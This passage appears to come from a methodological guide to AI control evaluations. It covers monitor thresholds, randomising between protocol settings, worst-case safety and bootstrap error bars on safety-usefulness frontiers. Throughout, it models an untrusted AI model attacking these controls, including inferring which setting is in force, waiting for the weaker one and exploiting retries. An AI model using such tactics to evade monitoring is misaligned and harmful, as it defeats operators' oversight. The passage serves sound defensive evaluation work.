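Each threshold needs its own attack search, so evaluators can usually test only a handful. It is better to space them by the share of honest work they flag, for example 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, with more of them in the range operators are likely to use. If thresholds are spaced evenly by score instead, and most outputs score between 0.4 and 0.6, several thresholds may flag nearly the same outputs. Warren and Dras similarly used percentages when they reported separate results for passing on up to 20% and up to 40% of questions.

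Evaluators should set these thresholds on data they don't use for testing. A threshold just above the highest of six honest scores flags none of the six, but on average it will flag one in seven new honest outputs. With 99 honest scores, it will flag an average of one in 100. Bouchard chose thresholds on half the questions and froze them before testing on the other half. When Chen chose a threshold on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, the advantage over random mixing was 11.4 points, close to the original 12.1.

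Protocols with two thresholds produce a cloud of points instead of a curve. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested 36 combinations of two rates for passing items along a chain of three models that looked for false statements. For three kinds of error, accuracy peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of items to the next model, but for another kind it peaked when the first model passed none. Choosing the best combination on separate data lowered accuracy by at most 0.52 points.

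Varying one threshold while the other stays fixed can miss the frontier. Suppose loosening the first gains 0.02 of usefulness and loses 0.01 of safety, while tightening the second loses 0.01 of usefulness and gains 0.01 of safety. Doing both gains 0.01 of usefulness with no loss of safety. Bouchard proves the equivalent rule for accuracy and cost, which is that at the best setting, adjusting any threshold trades one for the other at the same rate. A search based on this rule came within 0.07 points of the accuracy found by trying every combination. More thresholds also make overfitting easier. Allowing a third model, and so a second threshold, can't lower accuracy on the data used for choosing, but it lowered average accuracy on new questions in 38 of 45 comparisons.

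Evaluators must also decide whether to define a cut-off by score or by the share of outputs flagged. In the first example, a cut-off of 0.65 flags three of the ten outputs, and so does a rule that flags the top 30%. On the six honest outputs alone, the score rule would flag one and the share rule about two. On the harmful outputs alone, the score rule would flag half and the share rule only 30%. A share rule keeps the workload steady, but it lets more attacks through when attacks are frequent. Under a share rule, the red team also has to consider how the model's other outputs affect which ones fall in the top 30%.

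A team that can handle only K cases has a third kind of limit, which Provost and Fawcett write as

TP × P + FP × N ≤ K

P and N are the numbers of harmful and honest outputs, and TP and FP are the shares of each that the protocol flags. If the number of outputs doubles but the team can still handle only K of them, the share it can handle halves. Provost and Fawcett note that this alone can change which classifier is best.

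Under a share rule, the honest and attack runs have the same setting when they use the same share, even if their score cut-offs differ. The cut-off might be 0.4 in the honest runs and 0.8 in the attack runs, and using 0.4 in the attack runs would make the setting stricter.

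## Filling in the curve by randomising between settings

A measured frontier is usually a few points with wide gaps between them. In the first worked example, A is at (0.40, 0.90) and B is at (0.80, 0.70). An operator who needs a usefulness of 0.60 has to know what safety is available at that level.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met the same problem with a system that screens requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyber-attacks. A cheap classifier decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Two thresholds set which scores count as uncertain, and each pair of thresholds gives one point on a chart of cost against error. They consider three ways to join such points, which give different answers for A and B:

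- **A step.** The operator can run only the measured settings. Getting at least 0.60 of usefulness means running B, so safety is 0.70.
- **A straight line.** The operator can trade one axis for the other smoothly, and safety at 0.60 is 0.80.
- **A curve above the line.** Safety at 0.60 is higher than 0.80.

### How a coin flip attains the line

If both axes are averages, the operator can get any point on the straight line by choosing between the two settings at random. Let λ be the probability of running A on a given task. The usefulness of the mixture is then

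u = λ u_A + (1 − λ) u_B

and the same formula gives its safety. A fair coin gives (0.60, 0.80), and as λ falls from 1 to 0 the point moves along the chord from A to B. Provost and Fawcett proved this for points on an ROC chart, with a weighted coin flip for each case. To reach a point a quarter of the way from A to B, the operator uses B a quarter of the time.

Mixing all the available settings in this way fills in their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The hull's upper right edge is the new frontier. In the first worked example, all four points on the frontier are corners of the hull, because each step to the right loses more safety per unit of usefulness than the one before. An extra setting at (0.60, 0.75) would also be on the frontier without mixing, because neither A nor B dominates it. But choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives a safety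 of 0.80 at the same usefulness, so with mixing there is no reason to run the extra setting.

A new setting could also lie above the chord. Kramár and colleagues note that a system trained to decide which requests to pass on might outperform their hull, though it would need more training. The chord shows what an operator can achieve with the settings already measured, not how an untested threshold would perform.

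They also found a fast way to compute the hull for two thresholds. It starts with the language model handling every request. The classifier can then take over requests from the bottom of the score range, labelling them harmless, or from the top, labelling them harmful. Each end has its own curve of added errors against language-model calls saved. The method takes the convex hull of each curve, splits the hulls into straight segments, and joins all the segments in order of slope, starting with those that add the fewest errors per call saved. This works because the errors at the two ends add up. Worst-case failure rates don't add up this way, since the strongest attack on one safeguard may be weak against another.

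An operator who has fixed weights for the two axes gains nothing by randomising, because a weighted sum of two averages is always highest at a corner of the hull (or equally high along a whole edge), and every corner is a single setting. Randomising is useful to operators who instead have a limit on one axis. In the first example, A was the best single setting for a failure rate limit of 0.15. Running A on 75% of tasks and B on the other 25% gives an average failure rate of 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15 and raises usefulness from 0.40 to 0.50.

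### When safety is a worst case

Safety in a control evaluation depends on the strongest attack, so it is not a plain average. Let f_A(a) and f_B(a) be the failure rates when the model uses attack a under each setting, and let F_A and F_B be the highest values they reach. A model that faces the mixture has to pick its attack without knowing which setting it will meet. The failure rate of the mixture is therefore

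F_mix = max [λ f_A(a) + (1 − λ) f_B(a)], over every attack a

No attack succeeds more often than F_A under A or more often than F_B under B. The expression in brackets therefore can't exceed λ F_A + (1 − λ) F_B for any attack, including the strongest one, so

F_mix ≤ λ F_A + (1 − λ) F_B

The right-hand side is the chord. The mixture lies exactly on the chord if one attack is strongest against both settings, and above it otherwise. The chord is therefore a guaranteed minimum level of safety, as long as the red team found the strongest attack on each setting. If B's true failure rate were 40% instead of 30%, the guaranteed upper bound on an even mixture's failure rate would be 25%, not 20%.

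In the next example, which is invented, the red team has found two attacks. Their highest rates match the safety of A and B in the first worked example.

| Setting | Usefulness | Attack 1 succeeds | Attack 2 succeeds | Failure rate | Chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% A, 25% B | 0.50 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.60 | 16% | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| B | 0.80 | 30% | 6% | 30% | 30% |

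The even mixture has a failure rate of 16%, below the chord's 20%. The mixture with 75% on A is both safer and more useful than A alone, so A is no longer on the frontier. The argument that the best choice is always a single setting no longer holds, because the safest choice between A and B is a mixture. Putting more weight on A than that mixture does makes attack 2 stronger, and putting less makes attack 1 stronger.

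Adding the trusted model helps further, if it is as safe as the evaluators assume. An operator who gives 20% of tasks to the trusted model alone, 60% to A and 20% to B gets a usefulness of 0.40, the same as using A for every task. Attack 1 then succeeds on 0.6 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.2% of tasks. Attack 2 also succeeds on 7.2%, down from 10% under A alone.

These gains depend on the two settings having different weaknesses. If A and B differ only in a threshold, I expect the same attack to be close to the strongest against both, so the mixture would stay near the chord. Settings from two different protocols seem more promising.

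### What the model knows about the draw

If the model can tell which setting is in use before it attacks, the advantage disappears. It uses attack 2 under A and attack 1 under B, so the mixture with 75% on A fails at 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, which is back on the chord. Any difference the model can observe between the settings, such as a longer delay under one of them, might reveal the draw. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the draw stays hidden if they claim safety above the chord. They don't need this evidence to claim safety at the level of the chord, at least when failures are counted per task.

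The operator doesn't have to keep the probabilities secret, because the 9% figure already assumes that the model knows the 75–25 split and picks its attack accordingly. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for image classifiers. When both sides may randomise, a defender who announces the best probabilities in advance does essentially as well as one who sees the attacker's probabilities first. In the two-attack example, a model that uses attack 1 one time in eight and attack 2 otherwise succeeds 9% of the time under either setting. The model can therefore guarantee itself 9% however the operator mixes the two settings, and the operator can hold it to 9% with the 75–25 split.

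Meunier and colleagues also give a small example of how much a hidden draw can help. Two classifiers each misclassify a quarter of cases without an attacker and every case with one. Mixing them evenly keeps the error without an attacker at a quarter and lowers the error under attack to three quarters. Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising can't lower the best achievable error when there is no attacker, which fits with the coin flip doing no better than the chord when both axes are averages.

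### Testing the mixture itself

Evaluators need to search for attacks against each mixture separately. Suppose they tune their attack against A, find attack 2, and then test the even mixture with attack 2 alone. They will measure a failure rate of 8% and report a safety of 0.92 at a usefulness of 0.60, but the true failure rate is 16%. The even mixture will appear both safer and more useful than A, when it is actually less safe.

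Simple arithmetic would catch this particular mistake. The strongest attack on B works at least as often against the mixture as B's share of the tasks implies, and the same is true for A:

F_mix ≥ λ F_A and F_mix ≥ (1 − λ) F_B

For the even mixture, the second limit is 0.5 × 30% = 15%, so 8% can't be right. If the evaluators have measured every attack under every setting, they can calculate how each attack performs against any mixture without running new experiments. In the example, this gives the correct 16%.

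Researchers who study image classifiers made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. In their setting, an attacker makes small changes to photographs so that the classifier mislabels them, and robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters* (2020) that for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case against an attacker who is penalised slightly for changing images. They trained such mixtures and reported a robust accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Ordinary accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

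Their tests were careful by the standards of the time. The attacker knew the probabilities but not the result of the draw, and they had adapted the attacks to the mixture. They also ran the attacks for five times as many steps as in training.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained mixtures in the same way and compared the standard test with a stronger one. For one small network, the mixture's robust accuracy was 61.1% on the standard test but 40.7% on the stronger one, compared with 45.7% for the single classifier. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 for five networks and two ways of limiting the size of the changes. In all ten cases, the mixture scored higher than the single classifier on the standard test and lower on the stronger one.

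Running the standard test with ten random restarts didn't help. The first mixture scored 63.0%, slightly higher than before. Evaluators who judged the search by whether extra effort found anything new would have been reassured.

The lower limit above would have shown that the 61.1% figure was too high. The mixture used the single classifier about 90% of the time, and attacks on that classifier succeed on 54.3% of images. An attacker who ignores the other classifier therefore succeeds on at least 0.9 × 54.3% = 49% of images, so robust accuracy could not have been above about 51%. The other classifier in these mixtures failed on essentially every image under attack, which puts the chord at 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41%, close to the true figure of 40.7%. Randomising therefore gained almost nothing over the guaranteed level, and the operator would have been safer using the single classifier all the time.

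The 2022 result showed that these trained mixtures were much weaker than they had appeared in the tests. It did not refute Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which is about an ideal second classifier and a penalised attacker.

### When mixing can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when mixing helps in image classification. They prove that the worst-case failure rate is a convex function of the probabilities, which extends the inequality above to any number of classifiers. For two classifiers, the result depends on the share of images on which the attacker can fool each classifier on its own but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier exactly when this share is larger than the difference between the two failure rates, and the best mixture is then an even one. Mixing therefore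 can't help if one failure rate is more than twice the other.

This is consistent with the two-attack example, where the failure rates are 10% and 30% and a 75–25 mixture still reaches 9%, because the attackers differ. The attacker in the theorem chooses a separate change for each image and knows which changes will work. The example assumes that the untrusted model uses one attack throughout, or at least can't tell in advance which tasks each attack will work on.

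Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the attacks work on the following ones.

| Attack | Works under A | Works under B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | tasks 1–2 | tasks 1–30 |
| Attack 2 | tasks 1–10 | tasks 11–16 |
| Combined: attack 2 on tasks 3–10, attack 1 on the rest | tasks 1–10 | tasks 1–2 and 11–30 |

A model that knows this table can use the combined attack, which succeeds 10% of the time under A and 22% under B. Against the 75–25 mixture, it succeeds 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 22% = 13% of the time. That is below the chord's 15%, but less safe than running A alone. With these tasks and a model this well informed, no mixture of A and B is safer than A.

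The combined attack is the strongest of the three against the 75–25 mixture. A red team that tested the settings separately would have no reason to keep it, though, because it only equals attack 2 under A and does worse than attack 1 under B. Measuring a list of known attacks under each setting is therefore a useful check, but it can't replace searching for attacks against the mixture itself.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper also describes a way to choose the probabilities. The method starts with equal probabilities, searches for the strongest attack on the current mixture, moves some probability away from the classifiers that fail most against it, and repeats. If every search finds the strongest attack, the probabilities approach the best ones. Evaluators could do the same with settings, although each round would need another red-team search. Changing the probabilities would also change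 the mixture's usefulness along with its safety.

They got a real gain from mixing when they used classifiers trained for the purpose. A mixture of five copies of the small network had a robust accuracy of 47.4% on CIFAR-10 under a version of the stronger test, compared with 42.0% for one copy. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 73.2% to 76.3%. Training five classifiers separately, from different random starting points, gave a robust accuracy of 45.8%. These gains are about a third of those the earlier mixtures had appeared to make under the standard test, and the designers measured them themselves.

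### One draw per task or one per deployment

If the operator cares about getting through a whole deployment without a failure, the result also depends on when the draw takes place. Suppose one attack is strongest against both settings, with failure rates of 0.1% and 1% per task, and the deployment has 100 independent tasks. With one fair draw for the whole deployment, safety is the average of the two settings' results:

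½ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = ½ × 90.5% + ½ × 36.6% = 63.5%

Drawing the setting separately for each task gives every task a failure rate of 0.55%, so safety is 0.9945¹⁰⁰ = 57.6%. The expected number of failures is 0.55 either way, but a single draw per deployment concentrates them in the deployments that get the weaker setting, so more deployments have none. This is always true when the model repeats the same attack and the tasks are independent, because the average of two numbers' 100th powers is never lower than the 100th power of their average.

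It is not always true when the model can vary its attack. The next table gives the chance of completing 10 tasks without a failure in the two-attack example with 75% on A. It assumes that the model can't foresee which tasks an attack will work on and that nothing shuts the system down.

| What the model knows | Fresh draw for each task | One draw for the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Never learns which setting is in force | 38.9% | 38.5% |
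| Knows the setting before each attack | 19.7% | 26.9% |

If the draw stays secret, it makes little difference whether the setting is drawn once or afresh for each task. The model's best plan against a single draw is to hedge by using attack 1 on two tasks and attack 2 on the other eight. But a single draw is harder to keep secret, because the model has the whole deployment to work out which setting it is under. With fresh draws, what it learned about the setting on the last task no longer applies. In practice, the choice is often between 38.9% with fresh draws and somewhere from 26.9% to 38.5% with a single draw.

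Drawing a new setting for each task is a poor choice if the model can see the setting before it acts and is free to wait. It can behave well under A and attack only under B, where attack 1 succeeds 30% of the time. Since a quarter of tasks go to B, it would rarely have to wait long. If the setting were drawn once for the whole deployment, three quarters of deployments would never run B.

Retries cause a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit randomness by asking repeatedly until they get a favourable answer. Suppose a model using attack 1 against the even mixture gets three independent attempts at a task. If the operator draws a new setting for each attempt, the model succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.84³ = 41%. If the operator keeps the same setting for all three, the probability falls to 36%. A single attempt succeeds only 16% of the time, so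 the number of attempts matters much more than whether the operator redraws.

Evaluators therefore have to treat the timing of the random draw and the rule on retries as part of the setting, and match both to the deployment.

### Whether an operator would accept a coin flip

An operator may object to letting a coin flip assign a task to a setting known to be less safe. If an attack succeeds under B, the operator will struggle to explain to the people harmed why it didn't use A, which would probably have stopped the attack. Kramár and colleagues also have practical objections. Fixed settings are easier to build, debug and reason about, and randomness gives attackers something extra to exploit. Their lowest-error system uses one fixed pair of thresholds. They lost nothing by not randomising, because they wanted the lowest error and both of their axes are averages.

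On the other hand, an operator who accepts a setting with a 10% failure rate is already gambling. In the two-attack example, refusing to mix means choosing A, which is less useful than the 75–25 mixture. A is also less safe if the draw stays hidden and the model can't pick its attack task by task. Random checks are a familiar safeguard for the same reason. Ticket inspectors don't announce which trains they will board, and few passengers think it negligent to leave the other trains uninspected.

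Much of the disagreement depends on what the operator's limit applies to. If the limit is an average failure rate of 0.15 over all tasks, the 75–25 mixture meets it even when the model knows the draw. If the limit applies to each task under the setting in force, B exceeds it every time it is drawn, whatever the probabilities. For an operator with this second kind of limit, the step is the correct way to join the points.

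Random assignment is also crude when some tasks could do much more damage than others. An operator would sensibly run A on the dangerous tasks and B on the rest. The chord doesn't apply to that arrangement because the assignment is no longer random. The tasks that go to B may be easier or harder to attack than average, and the model may be able to infer the setting from the task. Evaluators therefore have to measure this arrangement as a new setting.

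A chart can serve both operators who randomise between settings and those who don't if it marks the measured settings as dots, joins them with a solid step line, and adds the chords between them as dashed lines labelled "with random mixing". A mixture should have its own dot above the chord only if a red team has searched for attacks on that mixture. The caption should give the mixing probabilities, when the setting was drawn, and what the red team knew about the draw.

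## Putting error bars on a frontier

Each operating point is measured on a limited number of tasks, so its position has a margin of error. Noise also affects which points are on the frontier, so error bars on the points don't give the frontier's margin of error. In the first worked example, B beats C on both axes, with a safety of 0.70 against 0.65. Suppose the evaluators measure each safety figure on a separate set of 100 tasks, and B's lead in usefulness is too large to doubt. C will still score higher than B on safety about one time in five, and the chart will then show C on the frontier.

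The 95% intervals around the two safety figures are about ±9 points each, so they overlap heavily. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that reading overlapping error bars by eye doesn't settle which option is best. Comparing B and C requires the error of the difference between them, which is smaller if both face the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the chance that C looks safer falls to about 12%. All the settings share the same baselines, so an error in a baseline shifts their usefulness scores together. If U comes out 3 points too low in the example with a 30-point gap, B's usefulness rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and A's from 0.40 to 0.44, but B stays ahead. Separate error bars don't show this shared movement.

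With enough data, a measured frontier comes close to every truly optimal option, as *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves for machine-learning models. But it can also contain points that are close to an optimal one on some axes and not on others. For example, a setting may be close to optimal in usefulness but look safe only by chance.

### Why the measured edge is too high

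Suppose 20 settings all have a true usefulness of 0.60 and a true safety of 0.80, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.04 on both axes. The method in the first worked example goes through the points from most to least useful and keeps each one that is the safest so far. If the errors on the two axes are independent, the second point has a 1 in 2 chance of being kept, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the average number of points kept is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. On average, the most useful of these is measured at about (0.67, 0.80) and the safest at about (0.60, 0.87), so readers would see a trade-off where none exists.

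The next table uses the same true position and a normal approximation.

| Settings tried | Points on the measured frontier | Highest measured safety, 100 tasks each | Highest measured safety, 1,600 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Using more tasks brings the false frontier closer to the true one, but it doesn't reduce the number of points on the false frontier. The example is extreme because real settings differ, but a fine sweep over a threshold can easily produce a dozen nearly identical settings.

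*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) describes this problem in physics, calling the measured front an "elitist selection" from noisy results. In its noisier simulations, the fronts looked reasonable, but repeated measurements at the same settings did not reproduce them.

To avoid this bias, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends estimating a frontier on split samples or by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise (or only fall) by averaging neighbouring points that break the order. Suppose the measured failure rates at three thresholds, from strict to lenient, are 12%, 9% and 14%. The middle threshold appears to dominate the strict one, so an ordinary frontier keeps the lucky 9% and drops the 12%. But a more lenient threshold shouldn't make the strongest attack less successful, so isotonic regression replaces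 the 12% and the 9% with their average, 10.5%.

The winner's curse over attacks has the opposite effect, making safety look too low. Suppose each of 20 settings faces 20 equally effective attacks like those in the earlier example, each with a true failure rate of 10% and tested on 100 separate tasks. The highest measured rate for a given setting averages about 16%, and the lowest of these 20 maxima averages about 13%, which is 3 points too pessimistic. Evaluators should re-test each setting's top attack on 100 fresh tasks. But if they use the same fresh results to pick the safest setting, its measured failure rate will average about 5%, which is 5 points too optimistic, because re-testing corrects only for the choice of attack.

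### Resampling the whole frontier

The bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the tasks already run, works for a whole frontier as well as for a single score. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the tasks into a selection set and a measurement set. Use the selection set to choose the settings and the strongest attack on each, then freeze both choices.
2. Run both baselines and all the chosen settings on the measurement set, once with honest work and once under attack.
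3. Draw as many tasks as the measurement set contains, with replacement. For each task drawn, take the results of every setting and both baselines together.
4. Recalculate the baselines, each setting's normalised usefulness and safety, and the frontier.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. Each time, record which settings are on the frontier and its height at a fixed list of usefulness levels.
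6. At each level, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the heights. For each setting, report its membership frequency, the share of resamples in which it was on the frontier.

If the operator doesn't randomise between settings, the height comes from the step line. If the honest runs and the attack runs use different tasks, step 3 needs a separate draw for each set of tasks. Variants of the same task have to stay together in both the split and the draws.

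The split in step 1 is necessary because resampling doesn't remove selection bias. With the 20 identical settings, the true safety is 0.80 and the highest measured safety is about 0.87. If the settings' errors are independent, resampling the same results adds a second round of noise, and the highest safety in a resample averages about 0.91. The lower end of the 95% band would be about 0.86, so the band would exclude the true value. Evaluating only four of these settings on the measurement set would reduce the frontier's overestimate from 0.07 to 0.04, and the overestimate nearly disappears when the settings are well separated.

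Some of the chosen settings will probably be dominated on the measurement set. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Mind the Gap* for the tuning of machine-learning models, where models that are optimal on validation data may not be optimal on test data. A control evaluator should plot every frozen setting, including the dominated ones, because publishing only the non-dominated ones would be another round of selection.

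Testing the chosen setting on fresh tasks shows how good it is, but not whether it was the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the selective winner's curse as the gap between the original estimate and the chosen option's true value, and the global winner's curse as the gap between that estimate and the best option's true value. It also notes that common formulas for correcting the bias make the estimate more variable, which is a drawback of using them in place of new tasks.

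A membership frequency of 90% doesn't mean a 90% probability that the setting is truly on the frontier. The bootstrap resamples one set of measurements, so a setting that scored well by luck in those measurements will also score well in most of the resamples. *Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts* (2025) does calculate such a probability for each design, but it starts from a known distribution of the uncertain conditions.

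The bootstrap also fails when an attack never succeeds. If 300 attack runs include no successful attacks, every resample also has none, and the interval for safety runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Evaluators should instead use the rule of three in this case, which gives a lower limit of 0.99. The trusted-only point also has a zero-width safety interval, because its safety is assumed to be 1.00. For small samples, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals below about 100 items, based on simulations, and the accompanying software reports no statistics below 15.

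### Bands for one level and for the whole curve

The 95% ranges in step 6 form a pointwise band, in which each range is meant to contain the curve's true height at one level of usefulness 95% of the time. The band is much less likely to contain the whole true curve. With independent errors at 20 levels, it would do so only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Neighbouring levels share settings and tasks, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 95%.

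A simultaneous band is meant to contain the whole curve 95% of the time. For each resample, evaluators divide the absolute difference between the resampled and measured frontiers at each level by the standard error there, then record the largest result. If 95% of these maxima are below 2.6, the band extends 2.6 standard errors on either side of the measured frontier. The multiplier would be 1.96 if the errors at all levels were perfectly correlated, and 3.02 if there were 20 levels with independent errors. Levels with zero standard error need separate treatment.

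The pointwise band is enough if the operator decided before seeing the results that the work requires a usefulness of at least 0.60. An operator who picks the most attractive level after seeing the curve needs the simultaneous band, because that level may look attractive by chance.

Economists and statisticians have worked out the theory for frontiers that plot a decision rule's accuracy against its fairness to different groups. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) describes such a frontier by the highest weighted score available for each choice of weights. It proves that the error of the estimated curve approaches a Gaussian process (a random curve whose heights are jointly normal), which allows tests of the whole curve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends the tests and confidence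 sets to data in which only some people's outcomes are known. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives finite-sample bounds that hold along the entire frontier. This work treats only sampling error, so it doesn't cover attacks that a red team missed.

When there are too few tasks to split, evaluators can compute a joint confidence region for all the candidates and take the winner's interval from it. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) narrows these intervals by focusing on the candidates close to the top.

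### Two frontiers that researchers resampled

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested ways of shortening the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. They plotted six versions of Qwen3-8B by average length and score on four benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the score was the share of responses that an automatic classifier judged safe. Two versions formed the frontier, the original and one whose reasoning was shortened with a method called TokenSkip.

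Zeng and colleagues then drew 10,000 paired resamples and recalculated the frontier in each. The frontier consisted of exactly the same pair in only 30.8% of them, although the original was on it in 91.2% and TokenSkip in 99.8%. They attribute the difference to nearby points that sometimes joined the frontier, and their published averages suggest two candidates. A version trained on preference data had 65.0% of its responses judged safe, against 65.3% for TokenSkip, a difference of one request in 400. Another version, L1-Max, averaged 505 tokens against TokenSkip's 500. Reversing either difference would add a point to the frontier. If each reversed independently in half the resamples, the frontier would be unchanged in a quarter of them, which is not far from 30.8%.

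| Benchmark | Same frontier recurred | Lowest frequency reported for a member |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 30.8% | 91.2% |
| AgentHarm (harmful multi-step tasks) | 67.8% | 77.7% |
| MMLU-ProX (questions in 29 languages) | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| FaithEval (unanswerable questions) | 95.3% | 97.5% |

The HarmBench frontier has the lowest recurrence rate, but another frontier has the least stable member, so evaluators should report both the recurrence rate and the stability of the least stable member. The AgentHarm frequencies may be too high because closely related tasks may have been treated as independent. The benchmark's 176 tasks are 44 harmful behaviours in four variants each, and Zeng and colleagues describe drawing test examples, which could mean they drew each variant separately.

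Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, put error bands on whole curves. They asked how accurate a model could be on a limited reasoning budget if it always stopped at the best moment. They generated 16 chains of reasoning per question for 963 questions with each of six models, cut every chain off at many positions, and sampled 16 answers at each position. For three kinds of stopping rule, they calculated the most accurate combination of stopping positions at every budget.

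They used a two-stage bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. For each resample, they drew questions, using the same draw for all six models, and then drew 16 chains for each model and question. They then solved all three optimisation problems again and recalculated the budget scale from the resample's cost of full reasoning, which corresponds to recalculating the baselines in step 4. They took percentiles at 101 budgets and stated that the bands are pointwise.

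The bands hold the sampled answers fixed, however, so they leave out the luck in picking the best stopping position. In a separate check with all 16 answers per position, full reasoning was on average 9.03 points less accurate than the best stopping position (95% interval 8.36 to 9.72). With only 4 answers per position, the expected gap was 11.07 points, because the maximum of noisier estimates tends to be higher. The gap was still shrinking between 12 answers (9.34) and 16, so the true gap may well be smaller than 9.03.

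### How much selection gains

Choosing the best of many versions can also bring a real improvement. To measure this for the low-compute classifiers in their screening system, Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. On separate test data, the chosen seed's weighted error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower across designs than that of the seed with the median validation error, though the median gain was only 0.3 points. Changing the design mattered far more, since the median seed had a test error of 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for a simple linear one.

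The best seed on the test data often did much better there than the seed chosen on the validation data. Some of that gap may be real, because the two datasets differed in kind. But evaluators who chose a seed on the test data would have reported the whole gap as an improvement, with no way to tell how much of it was luck.

An ordinary bootstrap couldn't give a useful interval for the chosen seed, because the same seed kept having the lowest validation error. Kramár and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test errors. They drew a new set of seeds from it, picked the one with the lowest validation error and recorded its test error, repeating this 20,000 times. They also compared designs by repeating the choice of a best seed for each. Their selected design beat one close rival in 51% of the resamples and another in 48%, so they had no grounds for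 ranking the three.

The error bars on the paper's main chart represent different things. For the classifiers, they show how the result would vary with another 100 seeds. For the language model, which was run once with no randomness, they show the effect of a limited test set. A caption has to state this, or readers will assume the bars are comparable.

### What resampling tasks leaves out

An interval covers only the kinds of variation that the resamples reproduce. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) ran two language models repeatedly on 164 programming problems and resampled whole runs. The better model's average success rate had a 95% interval of 92.9% to 93.8%, which describes new runs on the same problems. If the model solved each problem either nearly always or almost never, an interval for new problems of the same kind would be about ±3.8 points, roughly nine times as wide.

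Resampling tasks also doesn't measure how much results would vary between red teams. In the earlier example, two teams' best attacks succeeded on 28% and 45% of tasks. With 900 tasks, the first team's interval would be about ±3 points, far too narrow to include the second team's result.

If the operator will deploy exactly the model and prompts that the evaluators tested, variation between training runs doesn't affect the result. That variation matters if the evaluators make a claim about a protocol in general, or if the developer will retrain the model. The evaluators then need to repeat the evaluation with several trained versions and several reasonable prompts, and resample those as well. Three training runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary between runs, however many tasks each trained version completes.

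A faulty scorer makes the same mistakes in every resample. Zeng and colleagues compared their classifier with human judgments on 513 responses. The classifier labelled 205 unsafe and people labelled 195 unsafe, a difference of about 2 percentage points. This difference is eight times the one-request gap between two of the versions on HarmBench, though an error that affected all the versions equally would leave their order unchanged. Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it averages the human score minus the automatic score over a labelled sample, then adds the result to the automatic average. Because the labelled sample is small, the interval also has to include the error from that sample.

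### Dividing a fixed budget

Evaluators can use their budget to run more tasks, which reduces the noise in each point; to test more settings, which reduces the gaps between points; or to search more for attacks, which reduces a source of error that confidence intervals don't capture. Fallah and colleagues derive the best way to divide a sample between demographic groups, but their problem has no equivalent of attack search, so control evaluators need a rougher rule.

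One such rule is to compare the standard error of safety with the effect of the latest round of searching. In the earlier search example, the best attack succeeded on 21% of tasks after 20 hours and 27% after 40. With 900 tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so at 20 hours another round of searching is worth more than another 900 tasks. Between 40 and 80 hours, the rate rose by only 1 point. If the evaluators have only 100 tasks at that stage, the standard error is 4.5 points, and they should spend the money on more tasks.

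Adding settings takes a lot of work because each needs its own search. For an operator willing to randomise between settings, a new setting between two measured ones helps only if it lies above the straight line joining them. For other operators, a new setting helps most in a wide gap near the level of usefulness or safety they need.

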